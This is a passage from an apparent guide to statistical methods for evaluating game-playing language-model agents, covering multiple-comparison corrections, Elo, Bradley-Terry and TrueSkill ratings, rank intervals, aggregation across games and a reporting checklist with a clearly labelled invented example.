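Developers who test every version have to use a stricter threshold. If 24 new versions are exactly as good as the old one and every version plays the same number of matches, comparing each new version with the old one at the 5% level gives at least one false alarm about 46% of the time. The chance would be 71% if each comparison used separate matches for the old version. It is lower here because all 24 comparisons share the old version's matches, so an unlucky run by the old version affects them all and false alarms tend to occur together.

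The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 24 comparisons, the threshold becomes 0.21%, which requires a z of about 3.1 instead of 1.96. With 50 matches per version, the observed gap must be about 31 percentage points, instead of 20, to be significant. The correction keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real improvements.

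*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) shows how pairing and correcting for multiple comparisons can each change the conclusions drawn from a small test. It gave six language models the same 30 legal cases and recorded whether each model's verdict flipped when the test swapped part of the input. The models' separate confidence intervals overlapped substantially, but McNemar's test on the shared cases found several differences at the 5% level. Only one of the two comparisons the paper relies on most remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

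A developer can avoid most of this loss of power by choosing one comparison before the matches, such as the final version against the old one over all roles. That comparison keeps the full 5% threshold. Any others are exploratory, and the developer can test the interesting ones on fresh matches. Choosing the role, game or opponent with the best result is also selection, even with only two versions.

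### When weak evidence is enough

A developer choosing between two prompts has to use one of them. If they cost the same to run and the choice is easy to reverse, it makes sense to keep the one with the higher win rate, even if the difference is far from statistically significant.

Wrong choices lower the average win rate only slightly, because the developer rarely picks the worse version when the difference is large. With 30 matches per version, the developer picks the worse one about 35% of the time if the true win rates differ by 5 points, but only about 6% of the time if they differ by 20. Multiplying each difference by the chance of a wrong choice gives an average loss of 1.7 points in the first case and 1.2 in the second. For win rates near 50%, the average loss is at most about 2.2 points, whatever the true difference.

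The developer needs stronger evidence if, for example, the new version costs twice as much per match or would replace a well-tested agent just before submissions freeze. The whole interval for the difference should then lie above the smallest gain that would justify the cost or risk.

A published claim also needs stronger evidence, because other developers may rely on it with different models and opponents. RLGaming could reasonably have dropped its memory layer after the agent won 10 of 60 games with it and 15 of 60 without it, but those counts are not enough to support a published claim that memory hurts untrained models.

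Published intervals may also leave out some of the noise. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If that were true of a game result with a reported z of 2.0, the real z would be between 0.8 and 1.2.

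## Ranking many agents when ratings are uncertain

When many agents play each other, an agent's win rate depends partly on which opponents it faced. A rating system corrects for this by giving each agent a single strength score, choosing the scores that together best fit all the results. This correction depends on assumptions about how strength affects the chance of winning, and after only a few matches almost any agent can rank first.

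### Bradley-Terry and Elo

The Bradley-Terry model gives each agent i a positive strength γᵢ. Its chance of beating agent j is

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

An agent twice as strong as another wins two-thirds of their matches. Elo ratings put the same strengths on a logarithmic scale, R = 400 × log₁₀ γ, so that only the difference between two ratings matters:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

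A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%.

To fit the model, a program can start every strength at 1 and repeat one update until the strengths stop changing:

new γᵢ = (wins of i) / (sum over opponents j of nᵢⱼ / (γᵢ + γⱼ))

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of matches between i and j. Once the strengths converge, each agent's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won. Suppose A beats B in 14 of 20 matches, B beats C in 14 of 20, and A never meets C. The first pass gives strengths of 1.4, 1 and 0.6, and the ratios converge to 2.33 to 1 to 0.43. A is then 147 Elo points above B and 294 above C, and the model predicts that A would beat C 84% of the time. That prediction depends on the assumption that one number describes an agent's strength against every opponent.

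### What a rating interval assumes

The usual confidence interval for a Bradley-Terry rating comes from a bootstrap that resamples the matches and refits all the ratings each time. The bootstrap assumes that the matches, or the groups it resamples, are independent and that no agent changed while they were played. It also treats the set of opponents as fixed.

The choice of zero point also affects the intervals. Only differences between ratings matter, so one value has to be fixed. In their first chess table, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the lowest-rated model, DeepSeek V3.2, to 0 in every resample, so its interval runs from 0 to 0 and the uncertainty in its rating widens all the other intervals. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for example, is rated 1325 with an interval from 1217 to 1428, but part of that width is uncertainty about DeepSeek V3.2. To compare two models near the top, a reader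 needs the interval for the difference between them. Plomecka and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the same fixed shift to all resamples, so even the last-placed model's interval reflects its uncertainty.

Matches between agents of similar strength narrow a rating's confidence interval faster than one-sided ones. The information in a match is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the expected score, so a match with a 90% favourite gives about a third as much information as an even one. Agents at the top and bottom of a table have fewer close rivals, so they tend to have wider intervals for the same number of matches.

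### TrueSkill

MindGames used TrueSkill, which describes each agent by a mean μ and an uncertainty σ. A new agent starts at μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.3. Before a two-player match, the chance that agent 1 wins is

Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²) )

where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given value and β, usually 25/6, is how much an agent's performance varies from match to match. After the match, the winner's mean rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was surprising and by more for the agent with the larger uncertainty. Both uncertainties shrink. If two new agents play and there are no draws, the winner moves to 29.2 ± 7.2 and the loser to 20.8 ± 7.2.

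In team games, TrueSkill adds up the mean skill ratings of each team's members and compares the totals. After the game, it updates each member's mean, again making larger changes for members with larger uncertainties.

The ± in the *MINDGAMES* tables is one σ, so a 95% range extends about 2σ on each side. Unlike a bootstrap interval, σ comes from the rating model's formula and shrinks as matches are added, even when the results vary more than the model assumes. This can mislead in MG-Ref, the offline test against frozen agents, where the four Secret Mafia opponents have uncertainties of 2.8 or 2.9. If one of them is 3 points weaker than its frozen rating, every match against it carries the same error, but the new agent's σ keeps falling as if such errors averaged out.

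### A leader with one match

In the Unlimited division's Codenames table, the highest-rated agent had played one match, and the next five had played between one and five each. RLGaming's agent, which had played 75 matches, ranked seventh.

| Agent | Matches | Win rate | TrueSkill | μ − 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odyssean, GameSwitchingAgent | 1 | 100% | 31.4 ± 6.7 | 11.3 |
| Odyssean, General simple | 5 | 80% | 31.2 ± 4.6 | 17.4 |
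| RLGaming, Stage2-Heavy | 75 | 68% | 30.4 ± 1.4 | 26.2 |
| In2AI, m-v3 | 53 | 64% | 29.9 ± 1.5 | 25.4 |

This result can occur without a software error. When a new agent and an established teammate beat two established opponents whose combined rating is 5 or 6 points higher than theirs, the new agent's rating moves from 25 ± 8.3 to almost exactly 31.4 ± 6.7. Its 95% range still runs from about 18 to 45.

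Ranking by the mean minus three uncertainties reverses the order, because this score is a lower bound on an agent's strength given its results, not an estimate of its strength. The two ratings imply a 56% chance that the one-match agent is stronger than RLGaming's. The lower bound still puts it far down the table because one win is very little evidence.

Organisers can also require a minimum number of matches. The MindGames minimum of 30 for Codenames removes the first six agents and puts RLGaming's agent first. This rule is easy to explain, but the number of matches is an imperfect measure of uncertainty. In Colonel Blotto, one Odyssean agent failed to qualify with 18 matches and a σ of 1.7, while an In2AI agent qualified with 31 matches and a σ of 2.2. The In2AI agent had won 97% of its matches, and expected wins provide little information about how much stronger an agent is than its opponents.

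The In2AI agent came second in that table at 44.5 ± 2.2, behind RLGaming's at 46.0 ± 0.9. The gap of 1.5 is about 0.6 times its uncertainty, so first place remained unsettled despite the minimum-match rule.

### The same matches in a different order

TrueSkill and traditional Elo both update ratings after each match, so the order of the matches can change the result. Traditional Elo adds K × (score − expected score) to the old rating, where K is a fixed step size. Suppose an agent starts at 1500, K is 32, and it plays 20 matches against an opponent whose rating stays fixed at 1500. If it wins the first ten and loses the last ten, it finishes at about 1452. If it loses the first ten and wins the last ten, it finishes at about 1548. A Bradley-Terry fit to all 20 matches at once rates the agent and its opponent as equal in both cases.

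The order of games affects TrueSkill ratings mainly because opponents' ratings are uncertain at first. An agent that beats a strong newcomer still at the starting rating of 25 gets too little credit, and TrueSkill does not revise that credit when the newcomer's rating later rises.

Team Tungsten shuffled its 434 matches 100 times and averaged the resulting ratings, which removes most of the effect of match order. The spread among the 100 results measures only that effect, so it could be tiny even if another 434 matches would give quite different ratings. To include the noise in the match outcomes, the team would also have to resample the matches. Shuffling is unsuitable for agents that learn from one match to the next, because the order of their matches carries real information.

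### When win rates and ratings disagree

In the Unlimited division of Secret Mafia, Revac_8 won 82.7% of its matches and CerebrAI's final agent won 82.0%, but their TrueSkill ratings were 13.9 ± 3.3 and 7.8 ± 3.0. Awu's first agent won 77.4% of its 53 matches but had a rating of −0.1, lower than that of another agent that won 62.4%.

Different teammates, opponents and match orders can all produce such gaps, and so can noise. Revac_8's rating is 6.1 higher than that of CerebrAI's agent, but the difference has an uncertainty of about 4.5, so its 95% range runs from −3 to +15. Because that range includes zero, the ratings don't establish which agent is stronger.

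All the listed Unlimited agents finished far below the starting value of 25, even though they all won more than half their matches. The unequal teams may explain this. If six new agents play and TrueSkill adds up their skills, the four villagers total 100 and the two Mafia total 50, so TrueSkill gives the Mafia a 1.4% chance of winning. Each Mafia win is then a major upset that raises two ratings and lowers four, so the average falls. It keeps falling until it is near zero, where two agents add up to as much as four, and it goes below zero if the Mafia win more than half the time. An entry based on gpt-oss-120b, which had played 538 matches and won 50.6% of them, stood at −3.7. This explanation is an inference, because *MINDGAMES* does not say how it entered the teams into TrueSkill, but the ratings are consistent with summed skills.

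Ratings also depend on the pool of agents being rated. In2AI entered the same trained 8-billion-parameter model in both divisions of the three-game track. Its average rating was 34.2 among the small models and 38.0 in the Unlimited division. The text-generation settings may have differed, but the two pools also had no common zero point, so ratings from the two divisions can't be compared directly.

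If two agents always play together, a team rating can measure only their combined strength, and any split between them is arbitrary. Mixing the teammates helps if each agent contributes about the same amount to every team. That assumption fails for a Codenames spymaster whose clues suit one partner and confuse another. Many benchmarks avoid the problem by filling a whole team with copies of one model, as Plomecka and colleagues do, so the rating measures how well the model plays with itself. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list how to credit individual models fairly in team games as an open question.

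### Rating Werewolf by model and role

A standard rating also ignores roles, so an agent that was often on the favoured side gets credit for it. For their 31,472 Werewolf matches, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used a method called game-theoretic evaluation, which works as follows:

1. Calculate each model's win rate in each of the four roles.
2. Set up an imaginary game with three players. One picks a role, and the other two each pick a model.
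3. Give each model-picker the difference between its model's win rate in that role and the other model's. Give the role-picker the size of the difference, whichever way it goes.
4. Allow for noise by using the probability that one model's true win rate is higher than the other's, which moves toward 50% when the data are uncertain.
5. Find an equilibrium, a set of probabilities for the combinations of role and models from which no player gains by deviating. Among the possible equilibria, take the one that spreads its probability most widely.
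6. Rate each model by its average advantage over opponents and roles drawn from that equilibrium.

The researchers repeated the whole calculation on 1,000 resamples of the matches. They report that their method gave tighter intervals and separated the top models better than a group version of Elo or OpenSkill, a rating system similar to TrueSkill. All three methods gave a consistent ranking.

The intervals are narrow partly because of the scale. The model-pickers favour the strongest model, so most comparisons are with that model, and its rating is close to zero almost by construction. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, in first place, has a rating of +0.10 percentage points with an interval 0.2 points wide. GPT-5 mini, in last place, has a rating of −6.8 with an interval 2.3 points wide. In the middle, the intervals for GPT-5.2 (−1.1) and Claude Opus 4.5 (−1.3) overlap almost completely.

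The role-picker earns most from roles in which models differ, so the method favours those "discriminative" roles. This assumes that a role matters more when it separates the models, however rarely an agent plays it. Suppose model A is 10 points better than model B as the Seer but 2 points worse in every other role. The Seer has one of the eight seats, so with random roles A would win half a point less often than B:

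1/8 × 10 − 7/8 × 2 = −0.5

An evaluation that focuses on the Seer role would rank A well ahead. That ranking may be right for a researcher who wants to know which model shares private information best, but it would mislead a developer who wants to predict results when roles are assigned at random.

### Apparent cycles

A rating system that gives each agent a single number implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Real agents can break this rule, as in rock-paper-scissors, but noise can easily produce the same kind of cycle. If three agents are equally strong, each is equally likely to lead in any pair, and two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Eight equal agents form 56 groups of three, so about 14 cycles would appear by chance.

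Noise produces fewer cycles as the number of matches grows. The Werewolf samples of 1,000 matches mentioned earlier contained 2.05 cycles on average, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found an average of only 0.05 in resamples as large as the full set. A developer who finds a cycle in a small tournament should play more matches between those agents before looking for a strategic explanation.

A surprising result between two models needs the same caution. In *Multicultural Spyfall*, Wibowo, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) had six models play a game in which four players know a secret place or food and a spy tries to guess it from their conversation. One model filled all four informed seats and another played the spy. Qwen3-30B had a rating of 1016 and Gemma 3 12B had 1003, so Qwen3-30B should have won about 52% of their 600 matches, but it won slightly under 47%. That is about 2.4 standard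 errors below the prediction. With 15 pairs of models, though, chance alone would produce at least one gap that large about a fifth of the time.

The ratings also depend on how well models follow the required format. Nearly a fifth of the Spyfall matches ended because a model quit, for instance by giving an unreadable answer. Llama 3.1 8B caused 71% of these endings, which partly explains its last place.

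### Rank intervals and ties

Listing agents from first to last makes their order look more certain than the ratings justify. A rank interval shows the range of ranks an agent could hold. One way to calculate it is to rank the agents in every bootstrap resample and take the middle 95% of each agent's ranks. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ranked agents in Werewolf using a voting method that treats each comparison between a winner and a loser as a ballot. GPT-5.2 was third, with a rank interval from 2 to 4, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview's interval included only first place.

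Another method uses the differences between ratings to find the range of ranks each agent could hold. An agent's best possible rank is one more than the number of agents that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of agents minus the number that are clearly worse. The small-model Codenames table from MindGames gives an example, with a 95% range for each difference and errors assumed to be independent.

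| Agent | Matches | TrueSkill | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 69 | 28.2 ± 1.6 | 1–4 |
| Corleone | 45 | 26.7 ± 2.0 | 1–5 |
| In2AI | 69 | 26.6 ± 1.5 | 1–5 |
| Odyssean | 44 | 25.5 ± 1.8 | 1–5 |
| STARS | 69 | 23.5 ± 1.5 | 2–5 |

The only clear difference in the table is that RLGaming's agent, ranked first, is better than STARS's, ranked last. Corleone's agent is tied with both, so the ties don't divide the agents into separate groups. Giving each agent its own range of ranks avoids having to choose where to split them.

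Ranks become much less certain when an evaluator divides the matches into categories. Wibowo and colleagues played 9,000 matches across ten combinations of language and topic, or about 900 for each. The ratings had margins of 11 to 13 points over all the matches. Within one combination, the margins were 32 to 57 points, roughly three times as wide, as expected with a tenth as many matches (√10 ≈ 3.2).

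Qwen3-30B rated higher than Gemma 3 12B overall and in six of the ten combinations, but lower in the other four. Wibowo and colleagues describe the two models as fluctuating between third and fourth place. The difference between two ratings within a combination has a margin of error of about 50 points or more, and most of these gaps were smaller. Only the largest, a 71-point lead for Qwen3-30B on local places in Egyptian Arabic, clearly exceeds it. Most of the reversals could therefore occur even if the two models' relative strength were the same in every combination.

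### Averaging across games

MindGames combined the ratings from its three-game track by taking a plain average for each agent, which gives more influence to games in which the ratings are more spread out. Among the small models, ratings ranged over 31 points in Colonel Blotto but less than 5 in Codenames, so RLGaming's agent could gain little from coming first in Codenames.

The average is also uncertain. In the Unlimited division, In2AI won with an average of 38.0 and RLGaming came second with 37.1. If the errors in the three games are independent, the difference of 0.9 has an uncertainty of 1.2, so there is about a one-in-four chance that RLGaming's agent had the higher true average.

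The leaderboard that Plomecka and colleagues published for Kaggle Game Arena in November 2026 combines match results instead of finished ratings. It fits one Bradley-Terry model to all ten games and weights each match by one divided by the number of matches in its game, so each game has the same total weight.

| Rank | Model | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 416–432 |
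| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 354–368 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 349–364 |
| 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 306–321 |
| 16 | GPT-6 Sol | 202 | 194–208 |
| 17 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 201 | 193–210 |
| 18 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 201 | 195–207 |

The researchers could separate the two models in 693 of the 741 pairs among the 39 models. First place is clear, but they could not separate second from third. The models in 16th to 18th place are within 0.3 points of each other.

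Gemini 4 Carbon's 63-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon in the combined ratings means an expected score of about 59% over an even mix of the games, not in each game. In chess, Carbon leads by 276 points, which means an expected score of about 83%. Combining the games also compresses the scale, because a model that wins easily in one game may lose in another. The chess ratings span 1,648 points from first to last, while the combined ratings span only 346.

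A single rating per model hides differences between games. Claude Opus 4.6 is 38th of 39 in chess, 25th in checkers and 27th overall. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that the leaderboard assumes each model has a single consistent strength and weights games equally even if they test similar skills. Five of the ten games are board games in which both players see everything, so these games get half the weight. Eleven models have no poker results, so their combined ratings are based only on the other games.

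Six other ways of combining the games kept at least four of the top five models in place and reversed the order of roughly 3% to 4% of all pairs. The choice of method therefore matters mostly for models that are close together.

The intervals do not account for changes in the pool of models. GPT-5.5 led the first release, which ranked 23 models, with a rating of 311. Its rating fell to 284 after 16 new models joined and the researchers updated the game-playing code of eight others. This 27-point drop is far larger than the margin of about 7 points, even though GPT-5.5's own entry had not changed.

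## Writing up the result

A good write-up states the conditions behind a win rate or rating and gives readers enough information to recompute the confidence interval and see which claims the matches support.

The developer can write much of the write-up before the agents play any matches. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI bodies, advises evaluators to define in advance what they want to measure, because the definition limits what they can later claim. "Wins more Secret Mafia matches than the old version against these four opponents" is a usable definition. "Is good at deception" would have to be defined further, because a win count does not measure deception directly.

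### A reporting checklist

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | The main result, chosen before the matches, and any secondary ones |
| Agent | Exact model version, prompts, memory, code, generation settings and dates of play |
| Earlier versions | How many the developer tried, and against which opponents |
| Rules | Version of the game, number of players, speaking order and time limits |
| Opponent pool | Exact version of every opponent and teammate, and how often the agent met each |
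| Matches | Number started and finished, by role and by seat |
| Seeds | The list of seeds, and how many matches share each one |
| Stopping rule | The planned number of matches, or the sequential test and its settings |
| Invalid actions and timeouts | How each affects the match and the score, with separate counts for the agent and for others |
| Exclusions | Games and matches left out, with the reason and the date of the decision |
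| Interval | The method, the confidence level, and the unit treated as independent or resampled |

Inconsistent agent names can make it unclear which design produced a result. *MINDGAMES* attributes the two-part agent that won 70% of its matches to team Phoebus, but also labels it "team_awu", and Awu is a separate team in the rankings. The rankings credit Phoebus with Revac_8, whose design appears under a third team name, Revac. A reader can't be sure which ranked entry used the two-part design. Including the same version number in the description and the results would make this clear.

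The model's settings belong in the description too. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) tested language models on AmongUs-X, a benchmark based on the video game Among Us. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model ran in a compressed 4-bit form, so its results may not hold for the uncompressed model.

A study can include many matches in total but have few behind a particular claim. AmongUs-X has 8,718 matches, but 8 of its 74 pairings between different models have only 20 each, spread over four set-ups of the game. A win rate from 20 matches has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Mirakhor publishes the count for every type of pairing and explains that GPT-5.4 played only against itself because of the cost.

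The most useful attachment is a file with one row per match, giving the seed, the role and seat, the other agents, the result and any errors. A reader can't run a paired test or group matches by seed from totals alone. *evalci* works from a table of individual results for this reason. If matches are missing from the file, the developer should say so, as the MindGames organisers do for the few missing from their public data.

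### A complete example

The following write-up is invented, including the agent, Lantern-3, and all its results.

> Lantern-3 is Qwen3-8B with the prompts, memory and code of release 3.0, at temperature 0.7. It played 96 matches of six-player Secret Mafia from 2 to 6 November 2026 under the MindGames rules, 16 in each seat. The four frozen MG-Ref agents filled the other five seats, and each agent took two seats in 24 of the matches. The developer had tried six earlier versions against the same opponents on other seeds.
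>
> The developer fixed the number of matches in advance and gave each match its own seed. The seeds determine the roles, so the developer chose them before play to give Lantern-3 exactly 32 matches as Mafia, 16 as Doctor, 16 as Detective and 32 as Villager. A player could retry an invalid vote once before being removed. A timeout by Lantern-3 counted as a loss. The results include every match started, and the developer tested no other games.
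>
> | Role | Matches | Wins | Win rate | 95% interval | Lantern-3 forfeits | Matches with another agent's forfeit |
> |---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
> | Mafia | 32 | 25 | 78% | 61% to 89% | 0 | 12 |
> | Doctor | 16 | 7 | 44% | 23% to 67% | 0 | 3 |
> | Detective | 16 | 6 | 38% | 18% to 61% | 1 | 2 |
> | Villager | 32 | 14 | 44% | 28% to 61% | 2 | 5 |
> | All, weighted by seats | 96 | 52 | 54% | 45% to 64% | 3 | 22 |
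>
> The role intervals are Wilson intervals. The total weights the roles by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and its interval uses the standard error for fixed role quotas, with the match as the independent unit. Lantern-3 lost all three matches in which it forfeited and two more in which it timed out, one as Mafia and one as Villager. It won 15 of the 22 matches in which another agent forfeited and 37 of the other 74.
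>
> Against these opponents, Lantern-3 won 54% of its matches, 11 percentage points more than the average for the other five seats (95% interval 1 to 21), and other agents' forfeits may explain part of that lead. It won more often as Mafia than on the village side, but the game favours the Mafia, and there are too few matches to rank its play in the three village roles.

The comparison with the other seats gives the 54% a baseline, since equally strong agents would not average 50% in this game. In each match, the developer subtracts the share of the other five players who won from Lantern-3's own result, which is 1 or 0. A Mafia win gives 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, because one of the other five also wins, and a Mafia loss gives −0.8. A village win gives 0.4 and a village loss −0.4. The average is

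(25 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.8 + 27 × 0.4 − 37 × 0.4) / 96 ≈ 0.108

For equally strong agents with these role quotas, the expected average is zero whichever side the game favours.

The results for single roles support much weaker conclusions. At a win rate near 50%, the rough margin is 17 points for a role with 32 matches and 25 points for a role with 16. The Wilson intervals are a little narrower, at about 16 and 22 points. The Doctor and Detective win rates are 6 points apart, but the margin on that difference is 34 points. With 16 matches per role, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two roles only if their true win rates were about 50 points apart. To measure the Detective win rate to within 10 points, the developer would need 96 Detective matches, or 576 matches in all at the rate the game assigns that role.

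Reporting four roles also raises the chance that at least one interval misses its true value. If the intervals are independent and each has 95% coverage, the probability that all four contain their true values is about 81%.

### A weak write-up of the same matches

Here is how a less careful developer might report the same invented results:

> Lantern-3 wins 63% of its Secret Mafia matches and 81% of those it plays as Mafia, which shows that it is a strong deceiver. It is also a better Doctor than Detective.

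The 63% comes from two choices that the text does not mention. First, the developer dropped three forfeits and two timeouts as "invalid" matches, although Lantern-3 caused all five, which raised the win rate from 54% to 57%. The developer then averaged the Mafia win rate (25 of 31, or 81%) and the village win rate (27 of 60, or 45%) as if agents played both sides equally often, which raised it to 63%.

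The claim about deception has little support. Under the random-voting model from earlier in the report, the Mafia win 87% of matches without deceiving anyone, and another agent forfeited in 11 of Lantern-3's 25 Mafia wins. The claim about the Doctor and Detective is based on a difference of one win. The weak version also omits the opponents, so a reader might take 63% as a forecast for any Secret Mafia match.

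Vague adjectives can mislead even when the numbers are available. In their work on Mini-Mafia, Costa and Vicente describe model rankings as highly consistent between detailed and minimal prompts. Elsewhere they report a correlation of 0.5 ± 0.2 between the scores, call it moderate, and warn that rankings depend on the prompt. The second description fits the number better. A reader who sees only the first would probably expect a much higher correlation.

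### Claims that more matches cannot support

Playing more matches makes each agent's win rate more precise, but it does much less to support a claim about language models in general, because the number of models tested limits the evidence for that claim.

In the Impostor Game, three of the four players receive the same secret word and the fourth, the impostor, receives a related one. The players describe their words and then vote on who the impostor is. Fu's *Who's the Impostor?* reports 90,720 matches among nine models. Models that were better at identifying the impostor tended to have better outcomes, with a correlation of about 0.61. The p-value is 0.17, which means that a correlation at least that strong would appear about one time in six if the two were unrelated.

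An approximate 95% interval for a correlation r across n models is

tanh( artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3) )

For r = 0.61 and n = 9, it runs from −0.09 to 0.91. The number of matches does not appear in the formula. More matches would reduce the noise in each model's scores, which tends to pull a correlation toward zero, but there would still be only nine points on the graph. If the true correlation is 0.61, a study needs about 19 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. (A standard test on nine independent models would give p ≈ 0.08 rather than 0.17, so Fu may have used a different test. Neither value is below 5%.)

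The same 90,720 matches do support a precise claim about speaking order, which the game randomised. Speaking in the middle or late reduced the impostor's chance of winning by 1.11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.64. Each match adds new evidence about that effect, at least for these nine models.

AmongUs-X raises the separate problem of whether the win rate measures the skill being claimed. In Among Us, Crewmates complete tasks while one or two Impostors secretly kill them, and the players meet to discuss and vote someone out. Mirakhor asked the agents before and after each discussion how likely each of the other players was to be an Impostor. An Impostor's deception score is positive if the discussion made the Crewmates less suspicious of it.

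In matches between different models, Crewmate ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with skill at detecting Impostors, while Impostor ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with skill at deception. Mirakhor tried three rating methods, including Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill, and none gave a correlation with deception above 0.22, because the match results barely reflected that skill.

Mirakhor's bootstrap resampled meetings within matches and gave an interval of −0.10 to 0.42 for the correlation between Impostor rating and deception. That interval covers noise in the scores of these 20 models. A claim about models in general needs an interval that treats each model as one observation. The formula above gives −0.25 to 0.60, so a moderate correlation remains possible. For the correlation with detection, the formula's wider interval is 0.57 to 0.92, which still excludes zero.

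Matches in which each model played against copies of itself are stronger evidence that an Impostor can win without deceiving the Crewmates. On average, each of the 21 models left the Crewmates more suspicious of it after a discussion than before, yet Impostors won about 26% of the matches. Mirakhor attributes these wins to efficient killing and survival. The score may understate deception, however, because suspicion might have risen further if the Impostor had said nothing.

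Llama-3.2-3B had the highest Impostor win rate in those matches, 60% of 120. It played against copies of itself, and it had the lowest detection score of the 21 models. Another thousand matches would make the 60% more precise but wouldn't show whether the model deceives well or the Crewmates are just easy to beat. A developer making a claim about deception should also report a direct measure of it, such as the change in other agents' suspicions.

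### Where the published advice disagrees

Miller's 2024 paper, which brought standard methods for error bars to language-model evaluation, recommends printing the standard error in parentheses below each score, with the number of questions and the number of independent groups of questions. In one reading test with several questions per passage, accounting for the grouping by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. For comparisons, Miller suggests reporting the paired difference, its confidence interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. The same methods apply to games, with matches in place of questions.

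The MindGames organisers are more concerned with whether a ranking reflects play at all. *MINDGAMES* recommends that future benchmarks separate clean matches from those affected by failures and report an agent's forfeits and its opponents' forfeits beside its score. MG-Ref also reports the rating, win rate, total reward and results by role, and gives none of them priority. Miller sets aside the quality of individual evaluations and addresses the precision of their results.

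Under Miller's format, RLGaming's small-model Secret Mafia agent would have a win rate of 73% with a standard error of 3.9 points, but readers would not learn that other agents made errors in 129 of its 130 matches. Under the MindGames format, a developer with five measures can emphasise the most flattering one. Choosing the main number in advance and printing the error counts beside it deals with both problems.

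The organisers and Miller also disagree about how many matches are enough. The organisers chose the MG-Ref match counts because TrueSkill ratings had largely settled by that point in the competition. Miller recommends calculating whether the test can detect the difference that matters. With 96 independent matches per agent, the test has 80% power only for gaps of about 20 percentage points or more, even if the ratings have settled. Miller's criterion is better for choosing between two similar versions.

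Since 2025, work on confidence intervals has moved away from Miller's default, the bell-curve approximation, because it fails in small tests. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling or the estimate is complicated. Ratings from mirrored matches meet that condition, so using a bootstrap for them is consistent with Miller's advice.

*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reprints a checklist for authors that puts more emphasis on explaining what an interval covers. Authors should state the source of variation, the method, the assumptions, and whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. The label matters for tables like those from MindGames, where a reader could easily mistake the ± for a 95% margin.

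There is still little official guidance on games. NAAIMES does not cover agent evaluations or the interpretation of results, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the US standards institute NIST calls for comments on draft guidance, acknowledges that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

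For game developers, the most useful part of NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) is its distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The interval for the population is usually wider because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so two models can differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the population. Miller's formulas are for population accuracy and assume that the questions were drawn at random. The MG-Ref opponents are a fixed set, so the interval from 45% to 64% in the invented example applies only to Lantern-3's win rate against those four agents.
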